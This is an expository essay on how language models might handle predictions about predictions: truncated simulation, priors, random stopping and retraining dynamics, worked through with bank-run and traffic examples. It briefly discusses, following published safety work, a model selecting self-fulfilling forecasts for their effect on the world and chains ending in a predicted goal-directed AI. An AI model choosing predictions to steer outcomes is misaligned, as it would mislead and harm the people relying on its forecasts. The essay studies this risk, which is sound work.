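# Recursive prediction in language models: limiting the depth of predictions about predictions with priors

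## When a prediction depends on other predictions

Recursive prediction is the prediction of something that depends on other predictions, which depend in turn on further predictions. Traffic forecasts are a common, mild case. They change which roads drivers take, so anyone predicting tomorrow's traffic has to allow for the forecast drivers will hear, and the forecasters have to allow for how drivers will respond. A large language model, which is trained on text to give probabilities for what comes next, may have to predict other predictors (people or systems that make forecasts), including copies of itself, whose outputs depend on what they expect the model to output. Tracing all of these dependencies would never end, so a model that gives an answer must have stopped somewhere, and its answer may depend on what it assumed at that point.

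### The language model as a predictor of the world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argues that predicting text is essentially the same job as predicting the world. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The procedure by which developers collect, filter and split up internet text turns the world into a stream of words, much as a camera turns it into a stream of images. To predict either stream well, a model needs some representation of the world behind it. What people write depends heavily on what is happening around them, so a newspaper report about a bank is hard to continue without some idea of how the bank is doing. On this view, a prompt works as evidence, and the model outputs what would probably follow in a world where that text had appeared.

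Hubinger and colleagues adopt the predictive account of language models as a working assumption that they find plausible. They also list other accounts, in which a model is a loose collection of heuristics, for example, or an agent that pursues long-run accuracy. They expect a model to represent the immediate surroundings of a text in detail and remote matters coarsely, rather than simulate the entire world perfectly, because added detail improves accuracy less and less.

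The world that a language model predicts contains other predictors. People ask language models about share prices and elections, publish some of the answers and act on others, and some of this output ends up in the text on which developers train later models. Hubinger and colleagues give an example from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They had the model write an article on the future of AI and then complete a line about who had written it, and it answered "an AI writer". They acknowledge that OpenAI's additional training may have biased the model towards describing itself as an AI, so the sample proves little about prediction in general. It does show that a model's output can reflect the possibility that an AI wrote the text.

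### A bank, a forecaster and a threshold

Suppose a widely read forecaster publishes a probability *q* that a certain bank will fail. If *q* is at least 0.4, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.70. If *q* is lower, they leave their money where it is, and the bank fails with probability 0.02.

The response map, *f*, is the function that gives the probability of an outcome when the forecaster has made the prediction *q* and people have acted on it. For the bank:

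- *f*(*q*) = 0.02 if *q* is below 0.4
- *f*(*q*) = 0.70 if *q* is 0.4 or more

If the forecaster publishes 0.30, depositors stay calm and the true probability of failure is 0.02, so the forecast was much too high. If the forecaster publishes 0.50, depositors run and the true probability is 0.70, so the forecast was too low. Only two forecasts, 0.02 and 0.70, are correct once published. Each is a fixed point, a prediction *q* with *f*(*q*) = *q*. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a correct forecast this way and traces the idea to 1954 papers by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon.

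A fixed point need not exist. Boeken and colleagues give the example of forecasting Covid-19 cases. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast puts the probability of many cases above one half, and in this simplified example distancing always keeps cases low. A high forecast therefore leads to few cases and a low forecast leads to many, so no published forecast could be correct.

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because someone made it. The forecast of 0.70 fits this description, since the bank would have been fairly safe had the forecaster published 0.02. But a forecast can be a fixed point without being self-fulfilling. A reader of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* gave the example of forecasting tomorrow's sunrise, which would happen anyway. The reply was that the term should perhaps require at least two possible fixed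 points, a condition the bank example meets. The wider field that studies such cases is called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, uses the term for situations in which making a prediction can change reality, in particular the part the prediction is about.

Bank runs are an established example in this literature. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper's response map is the smooth curve *f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9), with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Many wrong forecasts are only slightly wrong on this curve. For example, a forecast of 0.5 leads to a run with probability 0.476.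 The sharp threshold at 0.4 produces larger errors and simpler arithmetic than this curve does.

Public odds on bank failures also exist outside the literature. On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens, so a contract's price can serve as a rough probability of that event. *MP Urges Regulators to Act as Polymarket Takes Bets on HSBC* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Polymarket was offering contracts on whether any of 19 of the world's largest banks would fail by the end of the year. Eastern Eye's *Polymarket Bets on HSBC and Lloyds Failure Put UK Regulators on Alert* (2026) put the total at more than $77,000 and reported concern about financial stability. That total is tiny compared with a large bank's deposits, and the reports do not establish that depositors react to these prices. The threshold of 0.4 is invented for the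 example.

### The regress, one step at a time

If someone asks a language model whether the bank will fail, the model has to predict *q*. The bank's accounts are not enough, because 0.02 and 0.70 are both possible answers for the same accounts.

Suppose further that the forecaster consults several language models before settling on *q*. To predict *q*, the model must then predict their outputs. But each of those models is answering the same question about the bank, so each must also predict *q*, and therefore all the outputs the forecaster will consult, including its own. A model that tried to do this in full would simulate the forecaster and the models the forecaster consults, and each simulated model would in turn simulate another forecaster and another set of models. Each simulation must wait for the one inside it to finish, so the computation never returns a number.

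Predictions can be nested without causing this problem. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post for the research group Redwood Research, Arun proposes asking a model in August to predict what it will forecast in September about its October forecast for a November election. The chain ends with the election result, against which developers can check the final forecast. In the bank case, however, the result itself depends on the forecast. Arun notes that the election result could also depend on the forecasts if they were public and affected how people voted.

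### Another predictor, a copy, and the model's own next output

How serious the circle is depends on whose prediction the model has to predict. If the forecaster has never seen the model's output and does not try to anticipate it, *q* is an ordinary fact about the world for the model. If the forecaster is going to publish 0.10, the correct answer is 0.02, whatever the model outputs. The forecaster may be predicting other forecasters, and the chain may be too long for the model to follow, but a correct answer still exists.

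This independence disappears when the forecaster publishes the output of a copy of the model. Two copies with the same parameters and input compute the same probabilities, so the published number matches the model's answer even though the copies don't communicate. If the model answers 0.30, the forecaster also publishes 0.30, and the true probability is 0.02. Only 0.02 and 0.70 can be correct, and the bank's accounts give no reason to prefer either. Inexact copies can cause the same problem. Hubinger and colleagues point out that models with similar training may give similar predictions, so their answers would also be correlated, though less strongly.

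Johannes Treutlein described the case of copies in a 2022 essay on training goals for language models, which Hubinger and colleagues cite. Treutlein suggested that a capable model might build a good model of the process that generates its training text and simulate that process. If a copy of the model had written some of the text, the simulation would contain the copy, which might simulate another copy, and so on. Treutlein also suggested that the model might reason about the whole loop at a higher level and output a fixed point directly. One way to end the loop, which the essay mentions, is to arrange models in ordered groups and train each group only on the output of earlier groups.

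A model that predicts its own next output can correctly give any answer, unlike a model caught in the regress, which has none. If it is asked which number it is about to give, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.95 would each be correct once given. In terms of the response map, *f*(*q*) = *q* for every *q*, so every prediction is a fixed point. Accuracy therefore no longer constrains the output, and Hubinger and colleagues remark that it becomes very hard to guarantee anything about what a model would do in this situation.

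Hubinger and colleagues also explain how a model could end up predicting its own output without being asked to. Language models usually produce text piece by piece, and the software feeds each piece back in as part of the next input. If the text differs detectably from human writing, a capable model may come to treat itself as the likely author, and its best prediction of what comes next is then what it would write itself. Whether this happens depends on whether the model is better at recognising its own text than at producing text that passes for human writing. They expect recognition to be easier, because some things are easier to check than to make. For example, it is quick to confirm the factors of a very large number by multiplying them, but finding those factors may be practically impossible.

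One remedy would be to keep the model from detecting that it wrote the input, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this can work, for the same reason. The other is to obtain a model that continues any input, whatever its source, as if it had appeared on the internet. They think that whether training produces such a model depends on which kinds of generalisation it favours. They still consider the problem minor, because a model that merely predicts its own next words is of little use, so developers have to solve the problem if they want a working product. They see no such natural incentive for models that predict other AI systems, or that predict events which their own predictions influence.

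### Stopping the regress early

Hubinger and colleagues discuss this regress in section 2.4 of their paper, which deals with self-fulfilling prophecies. They write that a model could reason about predictions of predictions in several ways, one of which is to approximate the recursion. The model could replace a simulation of another predictor with a prior, which is a probability distribution over what that predictor will say. It could also simulate the recursion only up to a certain depth, or combine the two methods. They do not consider approximation necessarily dangerous, but they call it "unclear (and thus worrying)" how the prior would be chosen and what predictions would result. They consider it more dangerous for a model to solve for a fixed point, since the model might then choose its prediction for its effect on the world.

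The remarks on approximation take up two sentences of a long paper. They are a conjecture about how future models might reason, with no experiment or worked example to support it. The authors' best guess was that models of their time did not really predict the future, and that a model asked for a text from a later year mostly wrote what someone in the present might write under a later date. Such a model would have little reason to consider what future predictors will say. The paper's open problems include when language models predict other AI systems and when they predict themselves.

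The idea behind the prior is still natural. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, an informal post, describes an imaginary prediction machine that represents most of the world at low resolution and adds detail only where it improves predictions. If a detailed model of itself would not help, the machine uses a rough "outside view" of itself. This fits the expectation that language models represent remote matters coarsely. In the bank case, an outside view of the forecaster would assign a probability to each of the numbers that forecasters tend to publish about such banks, and would ignore how this forecaster arrives at *q*.

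Truncated simulation keeps some of the reasoning. The model simulates predictors inside predictors for a limited number of levels, then assumes a prediction at the last level without further reasoning. This assumed number is the base prediction, *b*. The depth is the number of times the model applies the response map, *f*, starting from *b*, so the answer is *b* at depth 0, *f*(*b*) at depth 1 and *f*(*f*(*b*)) at depth 2. For the same bank and depositors, the answer at depth 1 is 0.02 if the base prediction is 0.10, and 0.70 if it is 0.50. A depth limit therefore still requires a prior. The base prediction is itself a prior that places all of its weight on a single number, and something in the model or its training has to supply that number.

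## Simulating other predictors to a fixed depth

Let *p*₀ be the base prediction and *p*ₖ the model's answer at depth *k*, so that *p*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*p*ₖ). At depth 3, the model predicts a predictor who predicts a second predictor, who predicts someone who simply outputs *p*₀. The calculation starts from *p*₀ and applies *f* once per level, so it always ends after *k* steps.

When the other predictor is a copy of the model, the model computes *p*ₖ by wrongly assuming that the copy stops one level earlier and publishes *p*ₖ₋₁. The copy runs the same computation, so it publishes *p*ₖ. People act on that number, and the true probability becomes *f*(*p*ₖ), which is *p*ₖ₊₁. The error in the published forecast is therefore the difference between *p*ₖ and *p*ₖ₊₁, so the false assumption matters little when the two are close. The model can check this by applying *f* once more.

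### Where the base prediction fades and where it stays

The simplest response maps are straight lines, *f*(*q*) = *a* + *bq*. Unless *b* is 1, such a line has exactly one fixed point *p*\*, where *p*\* = *a* + *bp*\*. Subtracting this from *p*ₖ₊₁ = *a* + *bp*ₖ gives

*p*ₖ₊₁ − *p*\* = *b*(*p*ₖ − *p*\*)

Each level multiplies the distance from the fixed point by *b*, so after *k* levels

*p*ₖ = *p*\* + *b*ᵏ(*p*₀ − *p*\*)

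Moving the base prediction by 0.1 moves the answer by 0.1 × *b*ᵏ. If *b* is strictly between −1 and 1, this change shrinks towards zero as the depth *k* increases, so the base eventually has almost no influence. A straight line that returns a valid probability for every *q* from 0 to 1 cannot have a slope above 1 or below −1, because it would rise or fall by more than 1 across the interval. The only such lines with slopes of exactly 1 and −1 are *f*(*q*) = *q*, where every answer is a fixed point, and *f*(*q*) = 1 − *q*. Response maps that bend or jump can be much steeper over part of their range.

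Suppose a published forecast of bank failure unsettles depositors in proportion to the probability *q* it gives, so that the probability of failure becomes *f*(*q*) = 0.3 + 0.5*q*. Starting from a base of 0.9, the first three levels give 0.75, 0.675 and 0.6375, and the sequence falls toward 0.6. With a base of 0.1, it rises toward the same number. At depth 5 the two sequences are at 0.609 and 0.584, so the initial gap of 0.8 has shrunk to 0.025.

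A forecast of congestion instead makes congestion less likely, since drivers avoid a road that they expect to be full. With *f*(*q*) = 0.9 − 0.8*q*, a base of 0.9 gives 0.18, then 0.756, then 0.295. The answers alternate below and above the fixed point of 0.5 and approach it slowly. The model needs 17 levels to get within 0.01 of it, against five for the bank with mild depositors. If the model stops at depth 3 and a copy publishes 0.295, the true probability is 0.664, so the forecast is poor even after three levels of careful reasoning.

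If drivers react even more strongly, so that *f*(*q*) = 1 − *q*, the answers never settle unless the base is 0.5, which is still the fixed point. From a base of 0.9, they alternate between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on whether *k* is odd or even. Extra depth does not bring them closer to 0.5, and an observer who knew the base but not the depth could not tell which of these opposite forecasts the model would give.

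For the bank with the sharp threshold, the prediction stops changing after the first level. A base of 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.4, so every level gives 0.02. A base of 0.5 gives 0.70 at every level. Both answers are correct once published, and applying *f* once more changes neither, so that check does not reveal that the base alone determined whether depositors run.

The smooth response curve for bank runs, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, falls between these cases. Its slopes at those points are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so the iteration moves away from 0.6. Bases below 0.6 lead to 0.1 and bases above it lead to 0.9, but the movement is slow near 0.6. A base of 0.5 gives 0.476 at depth 1, 0.410 at depth 3 and 0.116 at depth 10. A model that simulates two or three levels on this curve mostly returns its starting assumption, slightly adjusted.

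Johannes Treutlein's 2022 essay on training goals contains two examples in which no answer is stable. Suppose a model predicts a number *n* and developers then train it to predict *n* + 1. Repeating this produces ever larger numbers. If the target is *n* + 1 modulo 10, so that 0 follows 9, the model may cycle instead. Truncated simulation to depth *k* from a base of 3 gives 3 + *k* in the first example, so the answer depends only on the base and the depth. In the second example, a depth of 10 returns the base. Treutlein called these training processes unrealistic, but thought it likely that several close copies of a model would contribute to the same training text.

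### Retraining as the same iteration

Developers carry out this iteration in the world, one round at a time, when they retrain a model on data that its predecessor influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when such retraining converges. In its setup, a developer deploys a model with parameters *θ*₀, and people's reactions to it produce a new distribution of data. The developer then chooses the parameters *θ*₁ that minimise the average loss on those data, deploys that model, and repeats. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from deploying it returns the same model.

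In one of their examples, a biased coin lands heads with probability ½ + *μX* + *sθX*, where *X* is a known feature equal to 1 or −1 and *θ* is how strongly the current model relies on that feature. The best model for the resulting data has strength *μ* + *sθ*, which is linear in *θ* with slope *s*, so the stable model has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − *s*). With *μ* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.25, retraining moves a model that starts at 0.2 to 0.25, then to 0.2625, and it approaches 0.267.

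For the general case the theorem uses three constants:

- *s* (ε in the paper) is the sensitivity, a cap on how far the distribution of data moves per unit of change in the model's parameters. The paper measures this by the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the distance it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other.
- *β* is the joint smoothness of the loss. It caps how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
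- *γ* is the strong convexity of the loss, a minimum on how sharply it curves upwards. A strongly curved loss holds the best parameters in place, so a small shift in the data moves them only a little.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *sβ*/*γ*. If *s* is less than *γ*/*β*, this factor is below 1 and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. If the initial distance from the stable model is *d*, then log(*d*/*δ*)/(1 − *sβ*/*γ*) rounds are enough to come within a distance *δ* of it. The proof uses Banach's fixed-point theorem, by which a map that shrinks every distance by a constant factor has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application leads there. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes the result as an algorithmic analogue of the 1954 work by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. It also points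 out that the result does not require a forecaster who could predict perfectly in private, which language models cannot do.

For a single probability with squared error as the loss, *β* and *γ* both equal 2, and *s* is the steepest slope of the response map. The condition then requires the slope to be below 1 everywhere, as it did for the straight lines. The theorem guarantees that the mild bank comes within 0.01 of its fixed point in at most seven rounds, and the congested road in at most 19. They actually take five and 17.

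Treutlein and Hudson show in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that retraining and truncated simulation match exactly for a wide class of losses. They score the forecaster by a strictly proper scoring rule, under which only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. If the last forecast was *p*ₖ, the true probability is now *f*(*p*ₖ), which is therefore the best next forecast. They add that the same procedure could describe either a training process, with *f* as the behaviour of the real world, or a predictor's internal reasoning, with *f* as its belief about that behaviour. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* makes a similar connection for developers, who can simulate as many rounds of retraining as they like without deploying anything if they know people's reactions well enough.

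Both versions depend on *f* staying the same. In the basic theory, according to the survey, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed, but real depositors would probably stop rushing to withdraw their money after a few false alarms. Truncated simulation similarly assumes that the predictor at every level faces the same public and understands it the same way. This is reasonable for exact copies, but less reasonable for a mixture of models and human forecasters.

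Perdomo and colleagues also show that dropping any one of the three conditions can make retraining fail. In one counterexample, a threshold reverses the outcome, as in the social-distancing example, and the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. In another, a stable model exists and the data can react arbitrarily weakly, but the loss is a straight line. Retraining then jumps from one end of the permitted range to the other, because the minimum of a straight line always lies at an end.

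Something similar happens if simulated predictors give yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. On the congested road, a predictor that expects a "yes" (*q* = 1) computes 0.1 and rounds it to "no". The next one expects a "no", computes 0.9 and rounds it to "yes". The answers keep alternating at every depth, whereas without rounding they would converge to 0.5. Simulating to a greater depth is therefore safer for a model that keeps track of probabilities than for one that imagines each predictor choosing the most likely outcome.

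The bank with the sharp threshold violates the convergence condition as badly as possible because its response map jumps. The iteration still settles after one step, but there is no guarantee that all bases lead to the same answer. Oesterheld and colleagues see some merit in this kind of arbitrariness. Repeated updating leads to honest forecasts, and the choice among fixed points depends on accidents such as the starting value, so the model does not select a fixed point in order to serve a goal. But the starting value still determines whether the bank fails, and an accidental failure is just as bad for depositors.

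The theorem is harder to apply to neural networks because their loss is generally not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than directly on its parameters. This is closer to a response map, since depositors react to a published number without knowing the network's weights.

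Retraining can also change the prediction more gradually than truncated simulation does. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a forecaster that moves a small step towards *f*(*p*) in each round instead of all the way. Near a fixed point, full steps converge if the slope of *f* is between −1 and 1, while small enough steps converge if the slope is below 1, however negative it is. For *f*(*q*) = 1 − *q*, a forecaster that starts at 0.9 and covers a tenth of the distance each round moves to 0.82, 0.756 and 0.705, and eventually converges to 0.5.

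Old data can have a similar stabilizing effect. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. For *f*(*q*) = 1 − *q*, forecasts that would alternate endlessly between 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.45 when each new forecast averages the outcomes of the last two rounds, and the swings die out. So a slow training process may find a stable forecast where a model that reasons level by level would keep changing its forecast.

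### A stack of coarser self-models

A truncated simulation can model some levels in less detail than others. Arun Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* considers a language model that has to predict whether a share price will rise or fall, when either prediction would come true because people would trade on it. In a comment under the post, Jose argued that a model needs some way of handling such cases even to predict the next word accurately. Jose thought the model would be more likely to use a stack of models of itself, each less faithful than the one above, than to solve for a fixed point. Jose was guessing about future systems, and the comment offers no experiment or formula.

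Such a stack is attractive because it limits the computation needed. If every simulated copy were as detailed as the original, each level would take as much computation as running the whole model again. If each self-model instead takes half as much as the one above it, the whole stack takes less than two full runs however many levels it has, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. In practice, the stack would end once a self-model became too crude to simulate anything and just produced a number, which is the base prediction.

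The slope of the response map determines how much the errors of coarse self-models matter. If the map is a straight line with slope *b*, an error *e* made *i* levels down changes the final answer by *b*ⁱ*e*. Suppose the first self-model is off by 0.01, the next by 0.02, then 0.04 and 0.08. With the mild bank's slope of 0.5, each error contributes 0.005, for a total of at most 0.02. On the congested road, the total could reach 0.074 if the errors all pushed the answer the same way. For *f*(*q*) = 1 − *q* it could reach 0.15, because errors don't shrink as they pass between levels. Using less detail at deeper levels is therefore a sensible way to save computation when people react mildly to forecasts, but a poor one when they react strongly.

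Perdomo and colleagues have a comparable result for retraining on limited samples, which adds some noise each round. With enough data per round, retraining still reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stays there, but their guarantee requires the sensitivity to be below *γ*/(2*β*), half the earlier limit.

At the bank with the sharp threshold, errors of up to 0.3 in the self-models above the base don't change the final prediction, because 0.02 and 0.70 are both far enough from 0.4. But the crudest self-model, at the base, can change it. If that model is too simple to include the depositors' reactions, it will probably predict from the bank's accounts and start the stack low, which leads to 0.02. If it is a rough impression of how forecasters talk about troubled banks, it may start the stack above 0.4, which leads to 0.70. How the crudest self-model is simplified could therefore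 affect the final prediction more than all the levels above it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the possibility that a chain of predictors predicting other predictors could end in a prediction of a future AI agent with its own goals. That would be a more troublesome base prediction than a number. The paper suggests including evidence in the prompt that people would build such an agent by a relatively safe method, which could give developers some control over what the chain ends in. They would not control the base prediction directly, since the model would still have to predict what such an agent would probably write.

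### Stopping at random

Another way to end the recursion is to make its depth random. The idea comes from the study of program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A natural program would simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's move. If both players submit that program, the simulations never end.

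*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate without simulating its opponent with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent and copies the result. The chance that a chain of simulations is still running after *k* levels is (1 − *ε*)ᵏ, which tends to zero as *k* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1 and both cooperate.

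A player also cannot gain by switching to a program that always defects, as long as *ε* is at most two thirds. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a player who defects against a cooperator. Against the random-stopping program, a constant defector receives 4 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is 1 + 3*ε*, which is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation when *ε* is within that limit. Only one of the two programs needs a positive *ε*, so a predictor that stops at random can end a loop with one that would otherwise simulate indefinitely.

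In episode 49 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety, Oesterheld described a shortcut that gives the same result. The program can first draw a depth, with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)ᵏ for depth *k*, then start from the base action and apply the responses *k* times. The average number of simulations is (1 − *ε*)/*ε*, or nine if *ε* is 0.1. Daniel Filan, the host, thought the back-and-forth seemed wasteful, and Oesterheld basically agreed. When two of these programs play each other, the response at every level is to copy, so the base action passes through unchanged and the simulations are unnecessary. The result is therefore only as good as the base action. If Oesterheld had written "defect" in the first line, two such programs would always defect. A programmer can choose that line, but a language model's base prediction comes from training, and probably nobody chose it.

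The same rule works for forecasts. With probability *ε* the model uses the base prediction, and otherwise it simulates the other predictor and applies *f* to its answer. With *f*(*q*) = 1 − *q*, a base prediction of 0.9 and *ε* = 0.1, the answer is 0.9 if the depth is even, which has probability 0.526, and 0.1 if it is odd. The mean answer is 0.521, but a single run returns either 0.9 or 0.1, so a model would have to average many runs, or calculate the mean directly, to benefit.

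For a straight line the calculation is short. The other predictor follows the same rule and has the same mean, *m*, so

*m* = *εp*₀ + (1 − *ε*)*f*(*m*)

With the numbers above, *m* = 0.09 + 0.9(1 − *m*), so *m* = 0.99/1.9 = 0.521. The right-hand side is a line with slope (1 − *ε*)*b*. Since *b* is between −1 and 1 inclusive, the slope is strictly between −1 and 1 for any positive *ε*, and Banach's theorem gives exactly one solution. At a fixed depth, the cycle arose because models at even and odd levels disagreed and nothing reduced the disagreement. Random stopping mixes in a little of the base at every level, which shrinks the disagreement by a tenth each time. The rule also avoids the false assumption about copies, since it treats the other predictor as following the same rule rather than stopping one level earlier.

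Fixed depths of nine and ten cost about as much as random stopping with *ε* = 0.1, which makes them a fair comparison:

| Response map | Base | Correct once published | Depth 9 | Depth 10 | Random stopping, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.5*q* | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.655 |
| 0.9 − 0.8*q* | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.446 | 0.543 | 0.523 |
| 1 − *q* | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.521 |
| Bank with threshold | 0.3 | 0.02 or 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.048 |
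| Bank with threshold | 0.5 | 0.02 or 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.680 |

Random stopping works best where the fixed-depth answers swing back and forth. It does worse where they converge quickly, because the base always keeps some influence on the result. A smaller *ε* reduces this bias but requires more simulations. With *ε* = 0.01, the mean for 1 − *q* is 0.502, after an average of 99 simulations. In the bank example, the forecast still depends on the base under random stopping, since the two starting points still lead to opposite outcomes.

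A unique answer can also be wrong. In the social-distancing example, no published forecast is correct, so random stopping can at most return a definite number. With a base of 0.9 and *ε* = 0.1, it gives a mean of 0.516, but if the forecaster published that, the true probability would be zero. Random stopping is one way of averaging over predictions made at different depths. A model could instead average over a prior on what others will say, without simulating anyone.

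The method may never finish when a predictor has to simulate several others, as when the forecaster consults several language models. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that with two others to simulate, each simulation starts 2 − 2*ε* new ones on average. With *ε* = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the expected number of simulations at the tenth level is about 357. With the same *ε*, if each program makes one random choice between stopping and simulating both others, the whole process has only a one-in-nine chance of ending.

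Cooper and colleagues address this by setting a single maximum depth for all the programs. The programs read a shared sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the position of the first number below *ε* sets the depth, *T*. A program that simulates others removes numbers from the front of the sequence before passing it on, so each simulated program starts closer to the first number below *ε*. No chain can be longer than *T*, however many predictors take part, and nothing in a simulated program's input shows that it is being simulated. Cooper and colleagues also give a version for programs with no shared source of randomness, in which each program sets the random numbers that its simulated opponents receive. This requires running the opponents' actual code. A language model that predicts what a competitor's model will say without running it can't set those numbers, and would have to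 assume a depth for it.

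## Averaging over a prior on what others predict

A model that uses a prior instead of simulating the forecaster averages the response map over the numbers the forecaster might publish. If π(*q*) is the prior probability that the forecaster publishes *q*, the model's answer is

Σ π(*q*) *f*(*q*)

For the bank with the sharp threshold, the only feature of the prior that matters is the weight it puts on forecasts of 0.4 or more. If that weight is 30%, the answer is

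0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.224

The calculation takes one step, and its answer changes gradually as the assumptions change. Adding ten percentage points of weight above the threshold raises the answer by 0.068. In a truncated simulation, by contrast, moving the base prediction from 0.39 to 0.40 moves the answer from 0.02 to 0.70.

### An outside forecaster and a copy

Suppose the model gives this answer for 1,000 such banks, each with an outside forecaster who never sees the model's output, and 300 of the forecasters publish 0.4 or more. About 210 of their banks fail, along with 14 of the other 700. That makes 224 failures, so the answer is calibrated, meaning that events the model gives a probability of 0.224 happen 22.4% of the time. Once a bank's forecast is out, its chance of failing is either about 70% or about 2%, but the model can't do better than 22.4% without knowing the forecast.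 If the prior is wrong and only 10% of the forecasters publish high numbers, the true rate is 8.8% and the model's answer is far too high.

If the forecaster publishes the output of a copy of the model, the published number is 0.224. That is below the threshold, so depositors stay calm and the true probability is 0.02. If the prior puts weight *w* on forecasts above the threshold, the model answers 0.02 + 0.68*w*, but the true probability is either 0.02 or 0.70, so the answer is correct only when *w* is 0 or 1. The prior still affects whether the bank fails, because a weight of 0.55 produces a published forecast of 0.394 and no run, while a weight of 0.57 produces 0.408 and a run. The error comes from treating the copy's forecast as uncertain when it always equals the model's own answer.

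### Averages of *q* and averages of *f*(*q*)

A model that reduces its prior to a single best guess before predicting what depositors will do will usually get a different answer. Suppose the 70% sits on a forecast of 0.10 and the 30% on a forecast of 0.60. The average forecast is then 0.25, and *f*(0.25) is 0.02, so this shortcut misses the possibility of a run. With equal weights on 0.10 and 0.80, the shortcut gives too high an answer. The average forecast is 0.45, and *f*(0.45) is 0.70, while the average of *f*(*q*) is 0.36.

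The two calculations agree for every prior only when the response map is a straight line, because the average of *a* + *bq* is *a* plus *b* times the average *q*. On the smooth curve for bank runs, the correct method gives 0.25 for the prior with forecasts of 0.10 and 0.60, while the shortcut gives 0.199. A rough estimate of the average forecast is therefore enough when people react in proportion to forecasts, but when they react at a threshold, the prediction must also account for how the forecasts are spread.

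*Conditioning Predictive Models* allows for a model that combines a prior with a limited depth. There are at least two ways to combine them. A model that is unsure which base prediction the chain starts from can run the chain from each possible base and average the results. At the threshold bank this gives 0.224 at every depth from 1 upwards. The model could instead assume that the innermost predictor does the averaging and reports only the result, 0.224. The next predictor then applies *f* to 0.224 and gets 0.02, which no longer reflects the 30% chance of an alarming forecast.

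### A prior over depths

A model may also be unsure how many levels of reasoning another predictor uses. Random stopping is one way to handle this. Given a base prediction, each depth produces a definite number, so a prior over depths implies a prior over predictions. The base prediction is still needed, however, and in the threshold bank example it determines whether the answer is 0.02 or 0.70.

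Economists have worked with priors over depths for decades, to explain how people play games against strangers. In the level-k model, a level-0 player does not reason about others, and a player at each higher level chooses the best response to the level immediately below. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that each player faces a mixture of all lower levels. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

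*w*ₖ = *e*^(−τ) τᵏ / *k*!

A player at level *k* knows the true proportions of the levels below, ignores everyone else, and rescales those proportions to add up to 1. The player therefore gives level *h* a weight of *w*ₕ/(*w*₀ + … + *w*ₖ₋₁). Camerer and colleagues justify the Poisson form by the limits of working memory. The ratio of level *k*'s share to level *k* − 1's is τ/*k*, so fewer and fewer players take each further step. On four of five data sets, letting the shares vary freely up to level 7 hardly improved the fit.

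In their leading example, a guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, with a mean of 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33.3 in both models. In the level-k model, a level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2. In the hierarchy with τ = 1.5, levels 0 and 1 have shares in the ratio 1 to 1.5, so the level-2 player gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7.

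| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

With more levels of reasoning, the level-k guesses approach zero, the game's fixed point, while the hierarchy guesses level off at about 22.3 because even a very deep reasoner believes, correctly, that many of the others are shallow. The average over the whole population is 33.5, and Camerer and colleagues report that experimental groups typically average between 20 and 35. The level-0 average also has more influence in the hierarchy. Raising it from 50 to 60 would raise a level-4 player's guess by 4.6 in the hierarchy and only 2.0 in the level-k model.

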